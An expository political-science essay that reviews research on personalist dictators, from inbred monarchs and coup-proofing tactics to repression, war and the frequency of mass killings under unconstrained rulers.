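Althaus and Baumann base their case on more extreme rulers. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture, according to a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider unreliable. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and ordered a film of their deaths. His minister Albert Speer later claimed that Hitler watched it again and again.

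If these accounts are right, incentives alone don't easily explain them. A frightened ruler has an obvious reason to execute plotters, and perhaps to do it horribly, but watching the film repeatedly doesn't make him any safer. That suggests some of the cruelty came from enjoyment, which could continue after the danger had gone. The accounts don't show when these men began to enjoy cruelty, because all three had held great power for years by the time of the worst stories about them.

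Finding that the three most notorious killers of the twentieth century were cruel also doesn't tell us how often cruel people become dictators, or how many dictators with similar personalities did much less harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that biographers and journalists probably notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused disasters and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Contemporaries often judged these leaders differently. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Churchill believed he could trust him. Perhaps Stalin hid his character well, or perhaps the signs look obvious only to people who know about the purges.

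Another objection is that ideology or circumstances caused most of the harm. Althaus and Baumann largely agree, and think extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They reply that personality still matters, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused far less harm. This is reasonable, but both men also faced more constraints than Stalin did. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964, while nobody managed to remove Stalin.

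There is good reason to think that violent struggles for power favour ruthless people, and the worst cases fit that view. Any estimate of how strong this effect is would be close to guesswork.

### Rulers chosen by birth

Hereditary monarchs are a useful comparison because an eldest son became king whatever his character or ability. If cruel people are more likely to win contests for power, monarchs who inherited their thrones should be less cruel on average than rulers who fought for theirs, other things being equal.

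Nobody seems to have run that comparison well, but economists have used heirs to study ability instead. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Its measure of ability comes from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who read the standard histories in the early twentieth century and graded monarchs on their intellect. He judged 123 capable, 128 incapable and the other 88 in between. Hereditary succession evidently didn't select for competence, though it may spare a country a ruthless ruler.

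Woods also graded how well each state did under each monarch, and states tended to do better under the monarchs he graded as more able. That correlation could easily mislead, since a historian who knows that a kingdom prospered may decide that its king was clever. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which made some monarchs less able than others but had nothing to do with how their states were faring.

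Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children's minds. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned until 1700, had a coefficient of 25.36% although his parents were only uncle and niece, because their ancestors had intermarried so often. He didn't talk until he was four, and Spain declined badly under him. Carlos III, who took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods thought him well balanced and efficient, and Spain flourished under him.

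The pattern holds beyond Spain. Across 238 monarchs, a rise of one standard deviation in inbreeding was associated with a fall of 0.31 standard deviations in the monarch's ability and 0.25 in the state's performance. If inbreeding affected the state only by making the monarch less able, then a monarch one standard deviation more able improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations (0.25 divided by 0.31). By the same method, such a monarch added about 16% to the state's territory and 14% to its urban population. These last two results don't depend on Woods's opinion of how well the state did.

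The method would fail if inbreeding were linked to the state's fortunes in some other way. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have arranged marriages between cousins for safety, leaving the next king both inbred and in charge of a weak state. Ottinger and Voigtländer tested this by ignoring how closely the parents themselves were related and using only inbreeding from further back in the family tree, and they found similar results. Inbreeding also seems to have made monarchs less emotionally stable, but in an exploratory analysis, intellect accounted for about three quarters of inbreeding's effect.

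A monarch's ability mattered much less where parliaments were strong. Ottinger and Voigtländer counted a monarch as constrained if institutions had placed substantial limits on royal authority in the years before the reign. Among unconstrained monarchs, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability raised territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16%. Among constrained monarchs, the effect was close to zero. The method has trouble estimating the effects for the two groups separately with precision, because inbreeding only weakly predicts ability in that part of the analysis. But inbreeding also did less damage where parliaments were strong, and in England the link between able monarchs and good results disappeared after 1600.

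These findings concern ability much more than kindness. Woods left moral traits out of his grades for intellect as far as he could, so a clever tyrant would count as an able ruler. Taking a neighbour's towns also counts as success on both objective measures, and able monarchs enlarged their urban populations mostly by gaining territory. They did govern better in some ways their subjects would have noticed, with sounder finances and better law and order, and they fought fewer foreign wars. But we can't tell from these results whether heirs treated people more decently than usurpers did.

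A ruler's character seems to matter more when nothing constrains him. If a king's intelligence affected his country mainly when no parliament could check him, the same is probably true of his cruelty. Any tendency for crueler people to reach the top would then do the most harm where rulers face the fewest limits. Rulers who inherit power can be cruel too. Ivan the Terrible inherited the throne of Moscow at age three, and in 1570 his men killed thousands of people in Novgorod.

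## How do personalist dictators govern compared with party and military regimes?

Few modern dictators inherit their power as Ivan did. Most take office with the help of officers, party colleagues or rebel commanders who could also remove them, and they become personalist rulers only if they escape that threat. Comparing those who escape it with those who don't is one way to see how constraints affect a dictatorship. The comparison is messy, partly because researchers disagree about which dictators escaped.

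### How a leader frees himself from his colleagues

A dictator's allies restrain him mainly through the threat of a coup. Milan Svolik, a political scientist who models dictatorship as a bargain between a ruler and his allies, argues that allies may depose a ruler once they suspect him of strengthening himself at their expense. The threat works only if enough of them will act together, and a ruler can gradually make that harder.

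Suppose five colonels seize power, one becomes president, and any three of the other four could depose him. He dismisses one, then gives the dismissed colonel's ministry to a second and his regiment to a third. The two who gained have a reason to accept the dismissal. If the president fills the empty seat with a cousin, a coup would need all three remaining colonels, including the two who gained from the dismissal.

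Geddes and colleagues think that whether a dictator can concentrate power in his own hands depends largely on how united the group that seized power is. A united group bargains together. If it is divided, the dictator can deal with each faction separately, and each will settle for less because he can turn to another. They add that officers in an undisciplined army can't promise that their juniors will obey them, so consulting them gives the ruler little protection.

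Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* reviews research suggesting that oil income lets rulers pay supporters without sharing power, and that a foreign protector makes a coup less likely to succeed. A failed coup can also strengthen a ruler for a while, because it gives the ruler a motive and an opportunity to remove rivals.

They also traced the steps that 466 dictators took between 1950 and 2010. Most began with appointments. In civilian government, 166 started by making high office depend on personal loyalty, and 83% of those did so in their first year. In the armed forces, 139 started by promoting loyal officers, and another 89 combined such promotions with purging rival officers or taking direct control of the security services. Only seven began with a purge alone, jailing or killing officers without a fair trial, and they lasted less than four years on average.

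Dictators who purged officers as their second step ruled for an average of 16 years, but this may be only because a ruler has to survive for some time before he can take several steps. These rulers typically waited about six years after their first step, and half of all the dictators were gone by about their fifth year. Anyone overthrown in his third year had little chance to join the group. The long reigns therefore may not mean that patience makes a purge safer.

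The ruler also needs soldiers who will defend him against other soldiers. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) describes how Iraq's monarchy mobilised troops in 1958 to support the king of Jordan, but the troops marched on Baghdad and executed the royal family. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard, under his younger son Qusay, to protect himself from a similar fate. He filled it with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region of Tikrit. These men could expect to lose their privileges, and perhaps more, under any other government.

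A ruling party can be another source of rivals, so a leader who inherits one often tries to limit its role to approving his decisions. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay began appointing people for their loyalty in his third year and gained full control of his party in his thirteenth. Other leaders build their own party. Fidel Castro appointed loyalists to office in 1959 and two years later merged Cuba's revolutionary factions into one organisation under his leadership.

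Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found 93 rulers who took none of these steps, and all but two of them held power only briefly, with an average of 2.7 years. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without taking any, so a dictator can stay in power for a long time under collective rule.

### Scoring personal power

Geddes, Wright and Frantz built their personalism index from eight observable signs, recorded for every year of a dictatorship.

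| In government and the party | In the security forces |
|---|---|
| High office depends on loyalty to the leader | The leader promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire |
| The leader has created a new support party | The leader personally controls the security services |
| The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee | The leader has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to him |
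| The committee is absent or merely approves his decisions | The leader jails or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

An index could simply count the signs, but some reveal more than others. Geddes and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner can't observe a pupil's ability directly and has to estimate it from answers to questions of differing difficulty. Here the hidden quantity is the leader's personal power, θ. The two-parameter version of the method usually gives the probability of seeing a particular sign as

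P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The value of b is the level of power above which a leader is more likely than not to show the sign, and a is how sharply the sign separates strong leaders from weak ones. If a were 1.5 and b were 1, a leader of average power (θ = 0) would have an 18% chance of showing the sign, and a much more powerful one (θ = 2) would have an 82% chance. The researchers estimate the values that best fit all the records together, then put the resulting power scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The average dictator scores a little under 0.4. Scores typically rise fast in a leader's first years and level off after about twenty.

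Some of that rise comes from how researchers record the signs. In the version that Chin and colleagues use, a leader who purges his officers once is marked for the rest of his reign. They reason that a first purge permanently changes how much the officers fear him. That is plausible, but a leader who jails his rivals in his first year and then consults his generals for two decades will stay marked throughout.

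The index also combines control over the security forces with control over the party, and leaders who have one don't always have the other. Chin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the two, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so two leaders with the same overall score may have quite different kinds of power.

Other measures disagree with this one even more. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared six measures in *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Three were designed for dictatorships: the index itself, the older classification of whole regimes by Geddes and colleagues, and a score based partly on how many offices the ruler holds and whether his relatives hold any. The other three, which also cover democracies, were Polity's rating of executive constraints, a rating of legal limits on the executive, and a count of the branches of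 government that can veto policy.

Among autocracies, pairs of these measures had correlations of 0.12 to 0.46, with most around 0.2. At 0.2, one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in another. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all are much more strongly correlated, at 0.73 to 0.92. The correlations among autocracies may be lower partly because Blattman and colleagues split each measure into personalist and institutionalised, which discards information about cases near the cutoff.

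All six measures broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was a personalist dictatorship. They disagree about Mao's China, which some classify as personalist and others as institutionalised. The two measures from Geddes and colleagues even disagree with each other about Iran, both under the Shah and under the ayatollahs. So many people died under Mao that classifying him as a party leader or a strongman could change which type of regime looks deadlier.

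Better research might not settle such cases. Geddes and colleagues point out that small groups often make a dictatorship's real decisions in private, and that what the government publishes may be false. Researchers therefore have to use the little they can see to infer who can overrule the leader.

### Frightened advisers and loyal officials

One reason to expect personalist rulers to govern worse is the dictator's dilemma, an idea that Blattman and colleagues take from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. People who fear a ruler hide bad news and pretend to support him, so he can't tell his real supporters from his enemies, or a working policy from a failing one. If he responds by punishing more people, the survivors have even more reason to lie. Any dictatorship can have this problem, but it is probably worse when one man decides alone. In a committee whose members the leader can't easily dismiss,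 someone may risk telling him that the harvest has failed.

Another reason is that rulers may prefer loyal officials to able ones. Chin and colleagues explain an official's loyalty by what he could expect if he abandoned the ruler. Suppose an uprising gives the ruler an even chance of survival, and his interior minister will receive 100 if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. Staying loyal is then worth 50 on average. An able minister should change sides if the next government would employ him on terms worth 60. A mediocre minister whose prospects elsewhere are worth only 10 should stay unless the ruler's chance of survival drops below 10%. At even odds, the ruler would have to offer the able minister more than 120 to keep him.

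These invented numbers illustrate why a frightened ruler might prefer incompetent subordinates. Relatives and members of his own ethnic group may be competent and still have poor prospects under any other ruler, which helps explain why Saddam recruited them.

Security services chosen for loyalty rather than competence may gather intelligence badly, and if they can't find the plotters they may punish a whole neighbourhood. They may also lose battles. Their incompetence matters less when they face an unarmed crowd. A former mercenary who served under one of Qaddafi's sons in 2011 said that killing three or four people at the front was enough to make the rest run.

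Selectorate theory, the account of winning coalitions by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also predicts that rulers with few essential backers will neglect schools and clinics. Blattman and colleagues' results support this on one measure of personalism and not on another. When they counted the branches of government that could veto policy, personalist autocracies had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality than institutionalised ones. When they used the score based on offices and freedom from the army and party, they could not distinguish these differences from chance, though private investment was lower. (They also found slower growth under personalist rule, again only on some measures.)

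Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who studies dictatorships and war, sorts regimes by whether anyone constrains the leader and whether the leader and his supporters are soldiers or civilians. Neither can be determined from the size of the leader's coalition.

### Are personalist dictatorships more repressive?

Political scientist Christian Davenport examined the years 1976 to 1996 and concluded that single-party governments were consistently the least repressive autocracies. He argued that a mass party connects rulers to the public and lets them influence it without force. By this reasoning, personalist rulers should rely on force more because they are the most cut off from the population.

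Møller and Skaaning (2013), in *Single-Party Autocracies, Ideology, and Repression*, thought that a party could just as easily make repression worse, because its members can watch people in every village and its ideology may make more kinds of behaviour punishable. They extended the study to 2007, added monarchies, and looked separately at violence and at four civil liberties. They measured violence on a five-point scale covering political killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. They adjusted for population, oil income, modernisation and the previous year's level of repression.

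The table shows where they found a statistically significant difference from single-party regimes.

| Regime | Violence | Speech | Association | Religion | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | More | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Military | More | Less restricted | Less restricted | No difference | No difference |
| Monarchy | Less | No difference | More restricted | No difference | No difference |

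Personalist rulers were more violent than ruling parties but about equally willing to silence people. In the raw averages, single-party regimes were only slightly less violent. When Møller and Skaaning accounted for communism separately, communist regimes restricted all four liberties more than other autocracies did but were neither more nor less violent. Their data start in 1976, after Stalin and Mao had done most of their killing, so these results don't cover communism's whole record.

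In *The Grim Reaper*, Alemán (2021) found a similar split across 121 countries between 1946 and 2010. Communist rule lowered freedom of expression by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and freedom to travel abroad by about 2.1 on a roughly six-unit scale. It had no detectable effect on torture or political killings outside the law. Military control worsened killings by about half a unit and torture by slightly less. Alemán excluded countries whose governments had lost control through civil war or occupation, so his results are weak evidence of how armies behave in those conditions.

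Alemán's explanation is that communist parties have so many members and official organisations that they can watch opponents and stop them early, while soldiers who seize power lack that reach and try to frighten people instead. He compares Chile and Cuba. Chile's military government killed or disappeared about 3,200 people. The Cuban revolutionaries shot about 600 people without due process after taking power in January 1959. Since then, he says, the Cuban regime has imprisoned many opponents, but extrajudicial killings have been unheard of.

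Castro's Cuba and Pinochet's Chile are hard to square with the view that personal power explains a dictatorship's violence. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use Castro as a well-known example of a leader who concentrated power in himself, and Pinochet is the clearest personalist on Blattman and colleagues' list. Both men dominated their governments, yet they treated their opponents differently. If Alemán is right, how much a strongman kills depends on the organization through which he rules, as well as on how few people can stop him.

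Alemán did not estimate the effect of personalist rule separately, and his military category probably includes many personalist regimes. He found some military influence in 82% of autocratic cases, while the classification by Geddes and colleagues counts only 13% as military regimes. Many of the cases that make up the difference may be strongmen who came to power in coups. In a second analysis, which allowed for hidden causes of both repression and regime type, he estimated the effect of military rule on killings at about seven units. That is implausibly large, because it exceeds the full length of the scale.

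Researchers can also use graded scores, which can change as a leader gains power, instead of assigning each regime a single type for its whole life. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used such scores in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* and concluded that repression increases as power becomes more personal.

Comparing regimes over time doesn't remove two other problems. One of the eight signs of personalism is that the leader jails or kills officers without a fair trial, and a measure of human rights abuse may count the same acts, so some of the relationship could be true by definition. A threat to the ruler could also increase both personalism and abuse. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government arrested large numbers of people and power became more concentrated in his hands. A comparison over time would show abuse and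 personalism rising together, but it would be hard to tell how much either contributed to the other.

Blattman and colleagues write that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than institutionalised ones. They say this in passing and don't test it, but they give examples. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a harsh autocracy with a fairly institutionalised leadership, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez had highly personal rule but was less fully autocratic.

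Both claims can be true, since an average difference allows many exceptions. The evidence that personalist rulers use more violence than ruling parties is fairly good, though the size of the difference is uncertain. There is little evidence that they censor more. This may be because senior party officials want to limit arbitrary arrest and torture, which could be used against them, but benefit from censorship as much as the leader does. If so, constraints from insiders mainly protect people from the kinds of repression that insiders themselves fear.

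### War and nuclear weapons

A personalist ruler may also be quicker to go to war. Blattman and colleagues argue that he bears less of the harm than a leader who must answer to others, and may keep more of the gains. Advisers afraid to contradict him may also let him believe the enemy will collapse. Blattman and colleagues cite Weeks's research as evidence that unconstrained autocrats start more conflicts, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list a higher risk of international conflict among the known consequences of personalist rule.

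Constraints don't guarantee caution, however, because officers who can overrule a leader may be as willing to use force as he is. The three service chiefs in Argentina's junta shared power, and in 1982 they invaded the Falkland Islands and lost. It therefore makes sense to separate soldiers from civilians, as Weeks does, before asking whether the leader is constrained.

Way and Weeks have also linked personalist rule to the spread of nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that nuclear weapons can deter foreign enemies without a large and capable army, which a ruler afraid of coups may not want. But few countries have tried to build them, so a few determined leaders could account for much of any pattern.

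### How personalist regimes end

Geddes and colleagues found that personalist dictatorships are the least likely to become democracies when they fall. Chin and colleagues think loyal security forces help explain why. In the dictatorships they studied, from 1946 to 2010, major nonviolent uprisings began in only about 4% of years. They argue that where security forces are personally loyal to the ruler, such uprisings are rarer, the forces are more willing to shoot, and the uprisings that do occur are less likely to lead to democracy.

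In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov gave key posts to members of his own clan, and his forces broke up a protest of a few hundred people in 1995 before it could grow. Belarus had much larger protests in 2020 and 2021, but Alexander Lukashenko's security services stayed loyal and arrested at least 30,000 people.

Grundholm reached a nearly opposite conclusion, that protests are more likely to remove personalist dictators than other dictators. The two findings may be compatible. If loyal forces deter weak movements from starting, the few uprisings that still break out will tend to be strong, and therefore more likely to topple any ruler.

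Removing the ruler doesn't necessarily end the violence. Favouritism divides the security forces into favoured units that would lose everything if he fell and neglected units that might do better without him. In an uprising, some soldiers defect while others keep fighting, as happened in Libya, Syria and Yemen after 2011. In Iraq, the men around Saddam had long expected to suffer if he fell. After the 2003 invasion, the United States purged officers who belonged to his party and disbanded the army, and many Sunnis joined an insurgency.

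## How often do unconstrained rulers commit mass killings?

Most dictators never begin a mass killing. No data set gives the share who do, but it is probably about a tenth, or a little more under looser definitions. Since the end of the Cold War, dictatorships have committed mass killings several times as often as democracies, at least within their own borders. All these figures depend on what researchers count, and researchers disagree considerably about that.

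### What the counts include

The broadest count comes from the political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who used "democide" to mean any murder by a government, including genocide, massacres, deaths in labour camps and the indiscriminate bombing of cities. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He later raised his estimate to 262 million for the whole century.

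Rummel collected published estimates for each event and usually settled on a figure between the lowest and the highest. But a midpoint between a careful count and an inflated one is still too high. Barbara Harff, who compiles a rival list, complained that his numbers nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses. The Soviet figures are the biggest problem. Rummel blamed Stalin for about 43 million deaths. In 2011 the historian Timothy Snyder put deliberate killings of noncombatants under Stalin at about 6 million, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites a world total of more than 84 million civilians killed in genocides and mass killings since 1900. That is much lower than Rummel's total, but still over twice the number of combatants who died in wars.

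Harff's list is much narrower. It covers genocides, in which the killers target an ethnic or religious group, and politicides, in which they target political opponents. The killers must intend to destroy at least part of the group, and a "substantial portion" of it has to die, though there is no fixed minimum number of deaths. Butcher and colleagues object that this definition makes intent hard to judge and leaves out attempts that were stopped early.

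Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino counted any episode in which state agents deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a distinct group, whether or not the killers meant to destroy that group. This definition is easier to apply than one that requires such intent, but it can turn decades of repression into one event. They count South Africa from 1976 to 1994 as a single episode.

Butcher and colleagues' Targeted Mass Killing data set has the lowest threshold. It includes episodes in which an armed organisation, state or non-state, kills at least 25 members of a political, ethnic or religious group in a year, aiming to destroy the group or make its members fear for its survival. The data set has 201 such episodes from 1946 to 2017. Butcher and colleagues class 85 of them as genocides or politicides, mostly because at least 1,000 people died and the killers had announced or organised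 the destruction of the group. From 1955 on, they find 72 genocides and politicides, compared with 44 on Harff's list.

Angola's civil war shows how such differences arise. Harff's list includes two episodes there. Butcher and colleagues include neither, because most of the civilians who died did so from hunger and disease, and because both armies killed their own supporters about as readily as the other side's.

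The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, counts killings by governments and by rebels or militias, but requires 1,000 deaths within a single year. It would exclude a government's killing of 400 members of a minority every year for five years, which could meet Ulfelder and Valentino's definition. About 1.4% of countries, or roughly two, see a new mass killing in an average year, according to the project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024).

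The Early Warning Project's latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025 and 2026 and puts Burma, Chad and Sudan at the top. India is fourth, with an estimated 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. India holds competitive elections, but its very large population is a risk factor in the model, and mass killings by groups outside the government also count. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a country's ruler is.

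Counts of killings that include those by rebels and militias can be a poor guide to rulers in general. In 2025, armed groups and governments killed almost 76,500 people in deliberate attacks on civilians, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, according to Transcend's *Conflict Trends* (2026), which reposts a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Governments killed almost 5,900 of them, or about 8%. Non-state forces in Sudan killed most of the rest.

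### Dictatorships compared with democracies

Geddes and colleagues attribute nearly 85% of government mass killings from 1989 to 2010 to dictatorships. They write that dictatorships rule roughly 40% of the world's countries. If a world of 100 countries had 100 mass killings in these proportions, the 40 dictatorships would commit 85, or about 2.1 each, and the 60 democracies would commit 15, or 0.25 each. The rate for dictatorships would then be 8.5 times the rate for democracies.

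However, the 40% describes the world around 2018, when their book came out. Dictatorships were more common in 1989, when communist parties still ruled much of Eastern Europe. If the average share over the period was 45%, the ratio falls to 6.9. At 50% it is 5.7, and at 55% it is 4.6. The true average probably lies in that range, so dictatorships seem to have committed mass killings about five to seven times as often as democracies.

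Even this range looks more precise than it is, because there are so few cases. Valentino (2016), in *Triggers for Mass Killing*, lists 32 mass killings by governments that began between 1990 and 2013. If democracies committed 15% of them, that would be about five. Suppose that half of all countries were dictatorships and that we reclassified two of those five democracies as dictatorships. The ratio would rise from 5.4 to 9.7. Some cases could be classified either way. Boris Yeltsin had won an election before his government began killing civilians in Chechnya in 1994, but scholars disagree about whether Russia was a democracy by then.

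A raw ratio also mixes the effect of dictatorship with the effects of poverty and war. Butcher and colleagues adjusted for income, population, armed conflict and coups, using data from 1946 to 2016. They divided autocracies into closed ones, which hold no real multiparty elections for the leadership, and electoral ones, whose elections are not free and fair. They also separated democracies that only have fair elections from liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also limit the executive. The table converts their estimates into odds, with closed autocracies set at 1.

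| Type of government | State-led mass killing (at least 1,000 deaths) | Targeted killing by a government (at least 25 deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 1 | 1 |
| Electoral autocracy | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Liberal democracy | Apparently no cases | Apparently no cases |

Butcher and colleagues estimate significantly lower odds of targeted killing by governments in electoral democracies, although they write that regime type is not significantly associated with such killing. Their estimates for liberal democracies are extreme, almost certainly because no episode in the data began under one.

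Electoral autocracies had higher odds of a state-led mass killing than closed autocracies, although a ruler who has to stage elections would seem to be slightly more constrained than one who doesn't. A closed autocracy can have a strong party or royal family that can limit the ruler, so these categories are a poor measure of how free the ruler is.

Studies that looked more directly at constraint disagree. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin, 2008), a conference paper, reports that limits on executive power were particularly effective at reducing mass killing, while mass political participation alone made it more likely. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) found that openings such as civil war predicted genocide and politicide better than the concentration of power did. The choice of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Explaining the onset of mass killing* (Wayman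 and Tago, 2009) showed that switching between Rummel's data and Harff's can significantly change which factors seem to predict mass killing.

### Killings by democracies and their colonies

Democracies do commit mass killings. Valentino's list includes India in Kashmir from 1990 and Sri Lanka in 2009, both under elected governments. But the list covers only killings inside a government's own country, and excludes foreigners killed in colonial wars or wars between states. The Early Warning Project also leaves out killings across borders, because wars between states have become too rare to model well. Applied to the past, such a rule would exclude most Holocaust victims, who lived outside Germany.

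Such rules make democracies look better than they should. They leave out, for example, civilians killed by French forces in Algeria and British forces in Kenya in the 1950s. Rummel did count colonial killings and the British and American bombing of cities, and at first he attributed only about 2 million deaths to democracies. But after reading about the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, he raised his estimate for all colonial killing in the twentieth century from under one million to 50 million. The new figure was little more than an informed guess, and not all of the colonial powers were democracies.

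Lists that begin after 1945 also omit most of the destruction of indigenous peoples. Butcher and colleagues mention the Tasmanian Aborigines, who lived under British rule, and the Yana of Northern California as groups that settlers may have wiped out or nearly wiped out. A colonial governor might answer to an elected parliament in London or Paris, but the people he ruled could not vote him out or take him to an independent court. To them he looked much more like an autocrat than the head of a democracy. Some of these killings could reasonably be counted as evidence about unconstrained rule, and doing so would narrow the gap between the two kinds of state without making unconstrained rulers look any safer.

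### The share of autocrats who begin one

The best starting point is *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016), which uses an updated version of Harff's list. It counts 41 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 2004, across 6,417 country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so about 0.6 episodes began per 100 country-years. This rate doesn't show how many rulers were responsible, because one ruler may hold power for thirty years and another for six months.

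None of the episodes on this list appears to have begun under a democracy, judging by the estimates of Butcher and colleagues. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced the steps that 466 dictators took towards personal power between 1950 and 2010. If we use 466 as the number of autocrats, and each of the 41 episodes began under a different one, then about 9% of autocrats began an episode.

The two sources cover different years. If we scale the number of dictators down to match the fifty years Kim covers, the share rises to about 11%. Some dictators probably began more than one episode, which would lower the share again.

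The figure is higher if we count all mass killings with at least 1,000 deaths, without requiring proof of an intent to destroy a group. Valentino counts 32 cases in 24 years, or 1.3 a year, a rate that would give about 81 between 1950 and 2010. Subtracting 15% for democracies leaves 69, or about 15% of the 466 dictators. This assumes that governments began mass killings as often during the Cold War as afterwards, which may well be wrong.

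So perhaps one dictator in ten began a genocide or politicide, and one in seven began a mass killing of at least 1,000 people. These numbers could easily be off by half. Both figures also leave out rulers who continued a campaign of killing they had inherited, and rulers who killed fewer people, such as the hypothetical president whose troops shot four hundred miners.

Revolutionary leaders are much worse than average. Kim counts 85 of them, defined as leaders who took power through armed force or mass protest and then radically changed their societies. Of the 41 episodes, 18 began while they ruled, so at most 21% of these leaders began one. Neither Kim nor Valentino gives a separate figure for personalist dictators. Møller and Skaaning found higher levels of violence under personalist rule, which suggests that the share of personalist dictators who began mass killings might be above average,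 but not by how much.

### How the risk adds up over a long reign

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if a ruler stays long enough. If the chance of a mass killing beginning is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a ruler has a 1% chance of beginning a mass killing each year, he has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of ruling for thirty years without beginning one, and a 26% chance of beginning at least one. The table applies the same formula to Kim's rates. Its last group includes elected leaders as well as autocrats who took office by their country's normal procedure.

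| How the leader took power | New genocides or politicides per 100 country-years | Chance over 30 years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | 2 | 45% |
| Coup or other irregular means | 0.8 | 21% |
| Regular procedure | 0.3 | 9% |

The last column is probably too high, because the risk is not constant and mass killings cluster in particular countries and periods. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them, or 28%. *Preventing Mass Killings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2017) reports mass killings in just under half of popular uprisings that made the most far-reaching demands on the state. An autocrat who never faces such a crisis has a much lower risk than the average suggests.

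Suppose, as an extreme example, that one country in ten is permanently in crisis and has a 10% risk of a mass killing every year, while the other nine have no risk. The average risk is still 1% a year. After thirty years, nearly every ruler of a crisis country would have begun a mass killing, and no other ruler would have. That is a little under 10% of all rulers, instead of the 26% that the formula gives.

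Mass killings also seem more likely to begin soon after a new leader takes power. Valentino found that in 44% of the killings on his list, a new national leader had taken power in the twelve months before the killing began. The share was 16% for the year before that, and 9% for the fifth year before the killing. All of these countries later had a mass killing, so the figures don't show how likely a new leader is to begin one.

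If the risk is highest early in a reign, the average yearly risk overstates the danger over a long one, because many of the years in the average come from rulers who had just taken power. Suppose 80 of every 100 dictators fall after five years and the other 20 rule for thirty. The yearly risk of starting a mass killing is 1.8% in the first five years and 0.2% after that. Half of all the years of rule are early ones, so the average is 1%. But a dictator who rules for thirty years has only a 13% chance of starting a mass killing, half the 26% implied by a constant yearly risk of 1%.

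Revolutionary leaders fit this pattern less well. Kim found that their risk was still raised ten to twenty-five years after they took power, and he mentions Mao, who launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, seventeen years into his rule.

### A few rulers account for most of the deaths

Mass killings differ enormously in size. In Rummel's original count, four regimes were responsible for about 128 million of the 169 million deaths, or 76%: the Soviet Union (62 million), communist China (35 million), Nazi Germany (21 million) and Nationalist China (10 million). His Soviet figure is far too high, but replacing it with Snyder's 9 million for Stalin would still leave the four regimes with about 65% of the smaller total.

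Mao's place in the ranking depends mainly on the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation. The famine killed tens of millions of people between 1958 and 1962. Rummel first left these deaths out because he thought Mao had not intended them. He changed his mind in 2005 and added 38 million, which more than doubled his figure for communist China.

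Hundreds of autocrats ruled in the twentieth century, but any estimate of the average number of people a dictator kills depends mostly on whether it includes Hitler, Stalin and Mao. These men also controlled very large populations, which they inherited with an existing state or conquered. Pol Pot killed a larger share of the people under his rule than Stalin or Mao did. Between 1975 and 1979, his government caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's about 8 million people.

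## What leads some rulers to kill on a mass scale?

Pol Pot wanted to turn Cambodia into a communist peasant society, and he was also fighting rivals within his own party. Van der Maat (2020) notes in *Genocidal Consolidation* that the two aims conveniently coincided. Pol Pot's government took so much rice from the north-west, a rival's region, that people there starved. A fully secure ruler would have no rivals to weaken, but he might still want to rebuild society.

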